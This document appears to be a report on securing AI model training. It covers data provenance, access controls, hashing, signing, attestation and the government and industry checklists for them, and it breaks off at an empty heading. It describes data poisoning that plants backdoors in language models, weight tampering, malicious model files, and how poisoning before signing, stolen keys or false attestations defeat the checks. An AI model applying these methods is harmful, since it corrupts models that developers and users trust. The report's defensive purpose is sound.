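# Checklists for secure model training: data provenance, access controls and model audits

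## How models are trained and where an attacker can interfere

Secure model training means protecting an AI model from tampering and theft while its developers build it. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model, and anyone who can alter the training data or code can change what the model does. Government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups therefore publish checklists of protective measures, called controls, for developers. A typical checklist asks a developer to record where training data came from, limit who can read or change data and weights, and have someone who did not build the model examine it and the process used to build it.

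The controls protect the training pipeline, which is the chain of steps, systems and people that turns collected data into a finished model. Few developers publish their full pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, released with its data, code, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during or after training). The Olmo 3 models are much smaller than the leading commercial models, but their release shows the training steps in order, with real figures.

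### From collected data to a released model

Developers first collect text. Most of it comes from crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, and the rest includes material such as scientific papers. The artefact (any file that the pipeline uses or produces) is now a pool of documents. After cleaning, Olmo 3's pool for the main stage of training held 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of a pool like this comes from strangers. An attacker can post text on a public page and wait for a crawler to collect it, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) points out. Sources also change for innocent reasons. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) observe in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that these changes enter the dataset unnoticed unless the developer recorded the state of the source at the time of collection.

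Cleaning and labelling turn the pool into a training dataset. Software removes duplicates and poor-quality pages, and human workers add labels where the training method needs them, such as ratings of answers. The developer also sets the share of each source in the mix. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An insider who changed those proportions could shift the model's behaviour without editing any documents. Labellers, the engineers who run the cleaning software and anyone else with write access to the storage can also change the dataset. Nobody is likely to catch a change by reading through the dataset, because it is too large. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the main training data of the smaller Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes.

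The training code is a separate artefact that sets out the model's structure and the settings of the run. It relies on a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, a ready-made library for this kind of computation, which relies on other packages that have dependencies of their own. Cesarano and Monperrus measured these dependencies in 48 open-source projects that cover the whole life of an AI system, from data handling to serving users. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, they draw in 11,508 packages, about 392 million lines of code in all. For every line that an operator chose, nearly four more were included through indirect dependencies. The developer's own engineers can change the training code, and the outside maintainers of any package it depends on can change that package.

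Pretraining is the long run in which the model learns from the bulk of the data. For the larger Olmo 3 model it took about 47 days, including two shorter stages on selected data, and used 1,024 specialised processors (GPUs) for most of that time. It produces a series of checkpoints and, at the end, a base model. Long runs crash, and engineers restart them from a recent checkpoint. This gives an insider an opening that ordinary software rarely offers. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, someone with access to the storage could alter a fresh checkpoint and force a restart, so that training continues from the altered copy. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) add in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, that many training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a run in progress.

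The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a much smaller dataset. It shapes how the model responds to users. The Olmo 3 team used three methods in turn: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for a good answer. Together these took about nine days. By the estimate quoted above, the data came to about 180 gigabytes, less than 1% of the volume used in pretraining, so the people who write or rank the answers have a large influence relative to the amount of text they handle. Many developers skip pretraining and fine-tune a model that someone else made, so they depend on the original trainer and on everyone who handled the model file in between.

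Evaluation produces the test results used to decide which checkpoint to release. It need not change the weights, but a person who controls the tests or their results can get a bad model approved. For that reason, the Coalition for Secure AI includes fraudulent evaluation in its list of threats.

The finished weights then go into storage, and from there to the developer's own servers or to a public model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Engineers often convert the file first, for example by rounding the weights so that the model runs on smaller machines, and each conversion creates a new file that someone could alter. Different teams usually handle different stages, and the model sits in separate storage between them. Storage administrators and any account with write permission can change the file. A much larger group may be able to read it, which is enough to steal the model.

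### Four harms

An attacker with access to the training pipeline can do four kinds of damage, which can be grouped by whether they affect integrity or confidentiality. The *information security* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary repeats the definitions of these terms in US law. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and confidentiality means preserving the authorised limits on who may see it.

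Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which the attacker adds or alters training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. It may produce a general bias or a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Poisoning is the only harm that may require no access to the developer's systems, because the developer's crawler collects the poisoned data.

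Tampering with weights also breaks integrity, but the attacker needs write access to a checkpoint or the final file, or a way to substitute another copy. An insider could overwrite selected weights, or fine-tune a copy on bad data and replace the original with it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that changes to a few weights might have little visible effect until they reach a critical threshold.

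Malicious code can hide in a software package or in a model file. Some model file formats can hold code as well as weights. Python's pickle format, a common way of saving data, can carry instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file, so Chaudhuri and colleagues advise against it and recommend the SafeTensors library. This attack breaches integrity because it puts unauthorised code into the pipeline, and it can also breach confidentiality if the code then copies out passwords or weights.

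Theft is an attack on confidentiality. The target may be the weights, the data or the training methods, which Cesarano and Monperrus note can be trade secrets. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their larger model at $2.75 million, based on a price of $2 per GPU-hour. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of that run without paying for it. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so a check for tampering won't detect the theft.

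A developer can therefore defend well against one kind of attack but not the other. Chaudhuri and colleagues address integrity and explicitly leave confidentiality to later papers. A company that followed their advice would be much better able to tell whether anyone had altered its models, but the models could still be stolen.

### The basic tools

Five terms recur in almost every checklist.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. NIST's *hash function* entry compares it to a fingerprint because it depends on the entire contents of the file and, with an approved method, nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. Someone who downloads a program can compute its hash and compare it with the one on the publisher's website. If the hashes don't match, the downloaded file differs from the one the publisher hashed.

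A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer creates it with a private key that only they hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the file has not changed since it was signed. A phone makes this check before it installs an update. As NIST's *digital signature* entry states, a signature does not keep a file confidential, so a thief can still read a signed file.

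Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry includes programs, which matters here because programs running under automated accounts do much of the reading and writing in a training pipeline.

Provenance is the history of a thing. NIST's *provenance* entry covers origin, ownership, location and changes, and may include the people and processes involved. Machine-learning engineers often speak of lineage instead, meaning the record of what they did to a dataset and which models were trained on it. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat provenance as the broader term because it also includes the systems used and the signatures on inputs and outputs.

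An audit is an examination of a model or a development process against stated criteria, by someone who did not build it. NIST's *audit* entry covers both internal and external audits, so a company that says it "completed an audit" may have used its own staff or an outside auditor.

### Why a model is harder to check than a program

Most of these tools come from software supply-chain security, which protects the steps between a programmer's source code and the program that a customer installs. Google had spent about a decade building such protections for its own systems when Chaudhuri and colleagues described how to extend them to AI. They treat training as a build, the step that turns source code into a working program. The datasets, framework and training code are the inputs, and the model is the output. Google could then apply two existing schemes to models: SLSA, a set of increasingly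 strict requirements for recording how software is made, and Sigstore, a free signing service. The resulting signed statements, called attestations, raise their own problems.

The analogy is useful, but it breaks down when someone needs to check for tampering. A security team that distrusts a program can read its source code. The team can also rebuild the program from that code and compare hashes; if the build is reproducible, a mismatch exposes tampering. Neither check works well for a trained model. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that no human can analyse a model's weights to predict what it may do. Testing helps, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a backdoor may respond only to an input that nobody tried.

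Rebuilding a model fails because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and must add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A GPU may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order specific to that hardware, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains. The differences are tiny, but training repeats such sums over many steps, and each step builds on the last. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that these differences alone can cause two runs with the same configuration to produce meaningfully different models.

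Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this matters for security. A checkpoint's hash identifies the file but doesn't show how it was made. If an attacker takes over a training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, the developer's systems will sign it as usual. An independent team that repeats the training on clean machines will get different weights, but this doesn't prove tampering, because the weights would have differed even without an attack.

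They go too far, though, in calling training inherently non-reproducible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a research team that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model, and concludes that careful settings can make training repeatable on a single platform and software release. Exact repetition is generally not guaranteed across different hardware or framework versions, but this is changing. *OPEN-1B* presents a training run in which anyone can recheck any step, bit for bit, on ordinary processors from several makers, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior* describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, as deterministic from end to end.

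Fully retraining the larger Olmo 3 model would take about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, so rechecking selected steps looks more practical. Even an exact match would prove only that the stated data and code produced these weights. If the data was poisoned, retraining would reproduce the backdoor.

Securing a trained model depends heavily on keeping records during training and restricting who can interfere. Evaluating these controls involves three questions. The first is whether a control works when a developer applies it properly, which an experiment can often settle. The second is whether developers apply it across the whole pipeline, not only in the parts outsiders see. The third is whether asking for it in a checklist changes results, since a developer who marks the item as done may have had the control in place for years or may change nothing.

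## What the checklists ask developers to do

Between July 2024 and February 2026, governments, standards bodies, an industry group and a research institute issued eight documents that a developer might use as a checklist for secure training. The documents overlap heavily, but they differ in their intended readers, how firmly each item is worded, and how much they cover model weights compared with data.

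### Who wrote the documents, and for whom

The most detailed guidance on building models comes from NIST. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's general guide to secure software to cover AI models. It is for companies that make models, companies that build products on them, and buyers of those products. Each task has a priority of high, medium or low, followed by items marked R for a recommendation, C for something to consider or N for a note. For example, PS.1.3 is a high-priority task to protect weights from unauthorised access and modification. Its recommendations include storing weights separately from training data and monitoring them continuously.

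Booth and colleagues write that their profile is "not a checklist to follow". They expect an organisation to adapt or drop items according to its own risks and costs. Private companies may use the profile voluntarily. It mostly states what to do rather than how to do it, though NIST is considering adding examples in a later version.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) looks more like a checklist. Its thirteen principles are divided into numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so even a "shall" binds only organisations that choose to follow it. The government names the groups mainly responsible for each principle: developers, the operators who deploy a system, or the custodians who control the data. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan for a code and a standard,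 and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures don't show how many respondents had put the principles into practice.

The code then became the basis of a European standard. The UK government (2025) said it would submit the text to ETSI, a European standards institute, and later update the code to match the result. ETSI adopted the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. It has the same thirteen principles as the code and, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, also builds on earlier guidelines from UK and US security agencies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline did not require developers to comply with the standard.

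ETSI refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing whether a system meets the standard. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is meant to inform future certification programmes. Certification requirements would need firmer wording than voluntary advice, because an assessor must decide whether a system meets them.

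The US National Security Agency wrote its guidance with two other US agencies and with security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It has ten practices:

1. Use reliable data sources and track provenance.
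2. Check that data has not changed in storage or transit.
3. Sign data revisions.
4. Use trusted computing infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt data.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details.
9. Delete data securely.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Some of the practices are technically precise. For instance, the NSA names AES-256 as the encryption standard and recommends signature methods that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer. Other practices, such as the one on reliable sources, are much looser.

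The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published supply-chain guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from New Zealand, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US co-signed it. The guidance is for organisations that develop or deploy AI, including those that buy most of their system from someone else. It pairs each risk with a question, such as how the organisation makes sure nobody has tampered with its training data. A buyer can put these questions to a supplier. Under the guidance, each organisation decides which measures to prioritise.

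The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, wrote its June 2025 paper for executives, security staff and AI engineers. The paper pairs threats with countermeasures and covers the training run in more detail than the government documents do, including the mix of data sources, the checkpoints and the code that defines the model's structure. The group says it will keep revising the paper.

RAND, a US research institute, published the most recent of the eight, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). The guide is for developers, security experts and policy staff, and comes with an online tool that suggests controls based on the user's answers. The authors do not intend it to replace compliance frameworks or legal advice. The part that lists the controls, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, gives each one a number. MT.ACG-2, for example, is to enforce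 least privilege for model repositories and training environments. The numbers let a developer and a customer refer to the same item, although most items are only a line long. RAND also ranks the controls by how much risk they could reduce, and offers the ranking as a starting point.

The eighth document is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most capable models. A developer that signs agrees to state which kinds of attacker it intends to withstand and to protect its unreleased weights against them.

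### The controls in pipeline order

These documents repeat requests under different names, so the table merges the main ones into sixteen controls. Most of the documents do not specify what would prove that a developer had carried out a control, so the last column lists records that an assessor could reasonably ask to see. Booth and colleagues come closest to specifying this. They want developers to set up their tools to automatically collect evidence such as attestations about the origin and integrity of training datasets.

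| Control | Harm it addresses | Who asks for it | Evidence that it was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where and when each item of data was collected | Poisoning | UK government, NSA, Coalition for Secure AI, Booth and colleagues | A source and date for every document in a random sample, plus a list of data of unknown origin |
| Choose reliable sources | Poisoning | NSA, Australian Signals Directorate | Written selection criteria and a dated list of approved sources |
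| Check and clean outside data before training | Poisoning, malicious code | Australian Signals Directorate, NSA, Booth and colleagues, UK government | Scan reports dated before the data entered the main store, and a record of what staff rejected |
| Hash datasets and check the hashes before use | Poisoning of stored data | NSA, Australian Signals Directorate, RAND, Coalition for Secure AI | Hashes from the time of collection that match those in the training log |
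| Sign the original data and each revision | Poisoning of stored data | NSA | A valid signature for every version in the change log |
| Record the cleaning steps and the share of each source | Poisoning | Coalition for Secure AI; Booth and colleagues for cleaning steps | Saved scripts and settings that match those used in the run |
| Apply least privilege to data and training systems | All four harms | Booth and colleagues, UK government, RAND, Coalition for Secure AI | A list of every account's permissions, with a reason for each |
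| Separate the training environment from other systems | Tampering, malicious code, theft | Booth and colleagues, UK government, RAND | Network settings, and a test in which outside connections fail |
| Fix package versions and verify the packages | Malicious code | Coalition for Secure AI; Booth and colleagues and Australian Signals Directorate for verification | A list of versions and hashes for the run, with scan results |
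| Have a second person review training code | Tampering, malicious code | Coalition for Secure AI | A second person's approval of the exact version that ran |
| Sign checkpoints and verify them before reuse | Tampering with weights | Coalition for Secure AI | A successful check in the log at every restart |
| Restrict access to weights and encrypt them | Theft, tampering with weights | Booth and colleagues, RAND; UK government in general terms | A list of all copies, who can read each one, and who approved any export |
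| Use model file formats that cannot run code | Malicious code | Australian Signals Directorate, Coalition for Secure AI, Booth and colleagues | An inventory of file formats, and loading software that rejects unsafe ones |
| Log and monitor access and changes | All four harms | Booth and colleagues, UK government, RAND, Coalition for Secure AI | Logs that the staff they cover cannot edit, and records of how staff handled alerts |
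| Test the model and protect the test records | Poisoning, tampering | Booth and colleagues, UK government, Coalition for Secure AI, RAND | Raw results tied to the hash of the released model |
| Publish hashes or signatures with the model | Tampering with weights | Booth and colleagues; UK government for hashes | An outsider's check of a downloaded copy |

Some controls create evidence automatically. For example, a system that refuses unsigned checkpoints logs each checkpoint it accepts or refuses. Others, such as choosing reliable data sources, leave no record unless someone writes down the reasons.

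### Where the documents agree and where they stay vague

All the groups ask developers to control access, and most also ask them to record provenance, use hashes and signatures, and keep logs. The work each request involves varies a great deal.

For provenance, the UK government says that documentation of public training data should include, at minimum, the data's source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection. The government expects that developers will discover poisoning after training, if at all. These records let a developer that hears of a poisoned website check whether and when it collected pages from that site.

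The Coalition for Secure AI asks for a manifest, a structured list of what went into training. It would include exact version numbers, the origin of each source, hashes, token counts and every change made while preparing the data, and it would also cover fine-tuning and validation data. The NSA wants the data's history kept in a signed database that lets users add entries but not remove them, so that no single person can rewrite it unnoticed.

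Booth and colleagues accept that some data has no known origin and ask the developer to document which data that is. For a model trained on the open web, the resulting list of weak points may be more useful than a demand for full provenance, which might only produce false assurance.

The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a matching hash cannot show whether someone changed a file before its publisher released it, a limit that a completed checklist can hide. If an attacker poisons a web page in March and the developer collects and hashes it in April, the hash can only show whether the poisoned version has changed since then. The NSA adds that data crawled from the web has no original curated version that anyone could have attached a hash to.

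The documents also disagree about file formats. Booth and colleagues give low priority to the build-tool task that includes safer formats, and ask developers only to "consider" these formats. The Australian Signals Directorate finds that safer formats rarely have significant drawbacks and recommends them wherever possible. The Coalition for Secure AI wants strict policies that prohibit unsafe formats. The stricter position looks better supported, because pickle files are dangerous and switching formats takes little effort compared with most of the other controls in the table.

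The checklists vary widely in how they cover model weights. The NSA's ten practices concern data, so a developer could complete all ten and still have done little specifically to prevent the theft of a finished model. The UK government devotes one provision to the confidentiality of data and weights, which requires "proportionate protections" where either could be confidential. Booth and colleagues go much further, recommending that staff have only indirect access to weights, so that an engineer could query a model but not copy its file. They also list encryption, hashes, signatures, approval by more than one person and air-gapped systems (computers with no connection to outside networks), and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to weights.

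Booth and colleagues tie the extra protections on this list to the level of risk but don't state which risks call for which protection, so the developer still has to make the hardest decision. An air gap would be excessive for a small open model but might be sensible for a very capable one. In separate work on security levels, RAND tries to address this by matching protections to kinds of attacker.

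RAND's numbered tables have a different weakness. The table on data in the design phase lists five controls: monitoring, encryption in storage, encryption in transit, access by security clearance, and a technique for computing on encrypted data. None covers where the data came from. Hashes and signatures for datasets appear in a neighbouring table on algorithms. A data team that used only the data table could secure its storage thoroughly without checking who wrote the documents stored there.

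Some of the vagueness in the checklists reflects the state of the science. The NSA describes filtering malicious data from web-scale collections as an active area of research and calls it "a best-effort endeavor", because nobody can yet prescribe exact methods. Access control requirements, however, could already be more specific. For example, an agency could easily require two named people to approve every export of weights.

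The NSA advises organisations to consider requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this certificate, since a supplier that never looked for poisoning could truthfully sign it. The NSA also describes a better option, in which suppliers attest to the filtering methods they used and provide test results to show how well those methods work. Buyers can compare these results between suppliers and ask a supplier with no results why it hasn't run tests.

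Checklists typically end with audits but give little detail about them. Booth and colleagues recommend "periodic audits of AI models" without specifying a frequency or any criteria. The UK government recommends independent testers for security testing but does not require them.

### Would two assessors reach the same verdict?

A checklist item is useful for comparing developers only if different assessors would mark it the same way given the same evidence. Two items from the NSA guidance show how much this depends on the wording.

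First, the NSA asks organisations to use trusted, reliable and accurate data and, "to the extent possible", to take it only from authoritative sources. Suppose a developer trains a model on a licensed news archive, Wikipedia and a large crawl of the open web. One assessor might pass the developer because no authoritative collection is large enough to train a language model and the developer filtered the crawl carefully, while another might fail it because most of the text came from pages that anyone could have written. Both would be applying the wording correctly, because it doesn't define an authoritative source or limit the share of other material, and "to the extent possible" can excuse almost anything.

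More expertise would not settle disputes over which sources to trust. In its advice on crawled data, the NSA calls decisions about which web domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". It suggests relying on agreement between sources instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Attackers can edit even Wikipedia, which many assessors would count as reputable, shortly before a scheduled copy is made. The Australian wording, which asks for "trusted and reputable providers where possible", has the same problem.

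A checklist item on data sources is easier to assess if it covers a decision by the developer rather than a quality of the sources. An assessor could check whether the developer wrote down its criteria, listed its approved sources, named the person who approved each one and recorded what share of the data came from elsewhere. Two assessors would probably agree on all of that. But these checks would show only that the developer documented its choices, which could still be bad.

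Signing data revisions looks much more objective. The NSA wants the original data signed, and each later revision signed by whoever made it. A computer checks whether a signature is valid, so any two assessors will get the same answer.

Assessors may still disagree about what needed a signature. If a cleaning program alters millions of documents overnight, one assessor might count that as a single revision of the dataset and accept one signature, while another might expect a signature for every altered document. The NSA's advice on storage points towards the second reading, since it calls for a new entry each time someone permanently updates a data element, for example by cropping an image. It is also unclear who "the person who made the change" is when an automated account did the work. The engineer who wrote the program, the one who started it and the owner of the account could be three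 different people.

The number of revisions that an assessor examines can also change the result. Suppose that 1% of a very large set of revisions lack a valid signature, that a single missing signature means failure, and that two assessors each check 100 revisions at random. Each assessor has a 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, chance of finding no fault. The two would reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time, even though they agreed on the rule. Checking every revision by computer removes this source of disagreement if the list of revisions is complete. If an insider changes a file without creating a log entry, the list won't show a missing signature, so assessors would also need to compare the files used in training with the last signed version.

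A standard could fix the signing item by defining a revision as any saved version of a dataset that a training run might use, naming an owner for each automated account, and requiring a check of every version. No similar change would make "reliable" something a computer could test.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

A NIST project could supply some of the missing precision. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls that many organisations already use and know how to assess. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An instruction to review access regularly could then state how often, so that two assessors could check it in the same way.

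NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. In August 2025 it released a concept paper proposing five, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, which covers using and fine-tuning systems such as credit scoring. The outline was a discussion draft for a workshop, and NIST asked for comments by 13 February to consider for a first public draft.

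On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project. The new name appears in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* and follows an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so the January outline keeps its old title. The renaming added no new controls.

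After the renaming, the project page still offered only the predictive AI outline. The overlay for AI developers, which is the most relevant to secure training, remained a proposed use case with no draft. NIST intends it to link the SP 800-53 controls to the practices that Booth and colleagues set out and to draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Until it appears, developers who want to combine these documents have to work out the links themselves, and may link them in different ways.

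### Which duties are law

None of the eight documents creates a legal duty by itself, but a developer's contract with a customer can make their contents binding. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and a model maker agree in writing who will carry out each task and how each side will attest that it has done so. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends putting security requirements and the right to audit the supplier into contracts.

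The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Signing the code of practice is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet this duty. Developers that don't sign must show it in some other way. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply, they will also require measures against data poisoning where appropriate. These systems include some of those used in hiring or credit decisions. The ETSI standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

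California regulates mainly through disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and modification. Developers must follow their frameworks and can face civil penalties if they don't. The state does not prescribe particular controls such as encryption or two-person approval, so a developer that publishes specific commitments takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" security.

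Once New York's RAISE Act is in force, it will similarly require large developers to publish a document describing their security protections and other safeguards for frontier models. Both states' laws require developers to publish a framework but let them choose most of the individual controls.

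## What signed records of data and training can prove

Developers can combine hashes, signatures and provenance records into a chain that runs from the raw dataset to the model a user loads. Each record lets someone check one claim, for example that a file has not changed since a named person signed it. Attacks succeed where the chain depends on a claim that nobody can check.

### From a list of files to a checked model

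A hypothetical company trains a small language model on three files. Its data manager first writes a manifest, which lists each file and its hash. The hashes in this example have four characters, but real ones are much longer.

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| news.txt | Licensed news articles | a3f1 |
| wiki.txt | Encyclopedia pages | 7c09 |
| forum.txt | Posts from public forums | e25b |

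The data manager then hashes the manifest and signs that hash with a private key. One signature covers all three files, because a change to any file would change its hash and therefore the manifest. The same method works for a finished model, which often consists of several files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software industry group, offers a free library for this and a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025), a blog post by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes similar signatures for the models in the company's NGC catalogue.

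The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) treats this kind of signature as the first of three levels. The second level links a model to the other models and components it depends on. The third adds structured claims that a program can check against an organisation's rules.

Anyone can create a key and sign a file, so a person checking the signature needs to know whose key it is. The Sigstore signing service has signers log in through an existing account and ties the signature to that identity. It also adds the signature to a transparency log, a public list whose entries nobody can edit or remove. The data manager can watch this log for signatures in the company's name that nobody at the company made.

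*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how Sigstore packages this in three layers. The innermost layer lists the files and their hashes. The next adds the signature, and the outermost adds the public key or the certificates that connect the key to an identity. A user can therefore check a file without asking the signer for anything else.

The manifest covers only the data, so the trainer uses an attestation to connect the data to a model. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for signed records of each step in a production process. An attestation in this format gives the name and hash of the output, followed by claims about how it was made. In the example, the attestation might state that the checkpoint with hash 58ce came from the manifest with hash d410, version 12 of the training code and a settings file with hash 0b77.

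Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a fuller set of claims about training. They want the attestation to cover:

- the datasets and how the trainer sampled them;
- the code and its configuration;
- the software packages and environment;
- the main settings, including random seeds;
- the type of processor and its software;
- the start and end times, with hashes of the training log and the output.

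SLSA's provenance format could hold many of the details needed to repeat the compression of a model. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the format has general-purpose fields for inputs and build settings. But developers aren't required to record those details in them, so two developers could both use the format and omit different information.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model and software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, now have versions for AI. An inventory alone is only a statement by whoever wrote it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, because developers write them by hand and nobody can verify them cryptographically. Signing the inventory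 and linking it to hashes makes later changes detectable, but the original entries could still be false.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) describes the last step, the check before someone loads the model. The user first decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks the signature and, if it is valid, accepts the signer's claims. The user's software also recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the signed one. If a claim later turns out to be false, the user can stop trusting that signer. This rule is workable for ordinary suppliers, but the first false claim may do damage before anyone discovers it.

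Tan and colleagues propose an automated gate that artefacts must pass before training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate checks any signatures and attestations, scans the files for harmful code, then admits, quarantines or blocks the artefact. In their worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no known signer and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what would make it acceptable, such as repackaging it in a safe format.

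Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works. They plan to measure what share of the steps in a set of attacks trigger at least one rule, and how often clean files cause false alarms. The first figure will mean little without the second, because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100%.

### Checking a file at the moment of use

If the company checks forum.txt on Monday and trains on it on Tuesday, an attacker can change the file overnight. Gan and Ghodsi argue that developers should ideally verify artefacts every time they use them, but this is slow with ordinary tools. GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a computer's main processor. At that rate, a file twenty times the size would take nearly nine minutes.

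Part of the delay comes from the common way of hashing a file, which needs each block's result before it can start the next. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes on the GPU, using methods that handle many blocks at once. One of these, the Merkle tree, hashes each block separately, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. About a million blocks take 20 rounds of pairing, so changing one block means redoing about 20 steps instead of rehashing the whole file.

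The other method, lattice hashing, adds the hashes of the blocks together. Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 9, and the system keeps only the last digit of the total. The sum is 17, so the combined hash is 7 whatever order the records arrive in. If someone replaces the last record with one whose hash is 4, the system subtracts 9 and adds 4 to get 2, without reading the other records. Real lattice hashes use long lists of large numbers, because anyone could forge a one-digit total. The method suits training data, which developers often combine from several sources and shuffle.

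Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry authenticated models up to 269 times faster than a version running on the main processor, and datasets up to 180 times faster. These are best cases, but they weaken the argument that checking every load is too slow. Sentry catches changes made at any point before the data reaches the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign and verify the files use secure systems, so Sentry cannot detect a dishonest trainer or a file that was already poisoned when it was signed.

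### Four attacks on the example

The table shows what happens when an attacker targets the invented company at different points, assuming that the company checks hashes, signatures and log entries before each training run and that users do the same before they load the model.

| Attack | Hash check | Signature check | Public log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters forum.txt after signing | Fails | Passes | Entry is genuine | Blocked |
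| Someone poisons forum.txt before signing | Passes | Passes | Entry is genuine | Succeeds |
| A thief signs a new manifest with a stolen key | Passes | Passes | Contains an entry the owner did not make | Succeeds until someone notices the entry |
| The trainer lies about the data used | Passes | Passes | Entry is genuine but the claim is false | Succeeds |

In the first case, an attacker with write access to storage adds poisoned posts to forum.txt. The file's hash changes from e25b to 91d4, so it no longer matches the manifest. The attacker could edit the manifest to list 91d4, but then the manifest would no longer match its signature. The controls work as intended if a failed check stops the training run.

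If an attacker poisons the file before the data manager signs it, all of these checks still pass, because e25b is the correct hash of the poisoned file. But once someone finds the poisoned posts, the company can search its attestations for every checkpoint that used this manifest, and users can find out whether they have one.

Someone who steals the data manager's key can replace forum.txt, write a new manifest and sign it. The hashes will match and the signature will be valid. If the company accepts only signatures that appear in the public log, the thief has to add an entry there, where the data manager might notice it. But someone has to be watching the log, and a training run may start before they look. The company could close this gap by writing the original manifest's hash, d410, into the reviewed training settings, so that a new manifest would need a second person's approval.

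A trainer can sign a false attestation with their own key. Suppose the trainer uses the three approved files plus a fourth, extra.txt, but signs an attestation that lists only the three. The checkpoint's hash is correct and the signature is genuine. The log would stop the trainer from secretly changing the claim later, but it contains no evidence that the claim was false. Someone other than the trainer has to observe the run or test the account afterwards to catch the omission.

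### Checking the trainer's account

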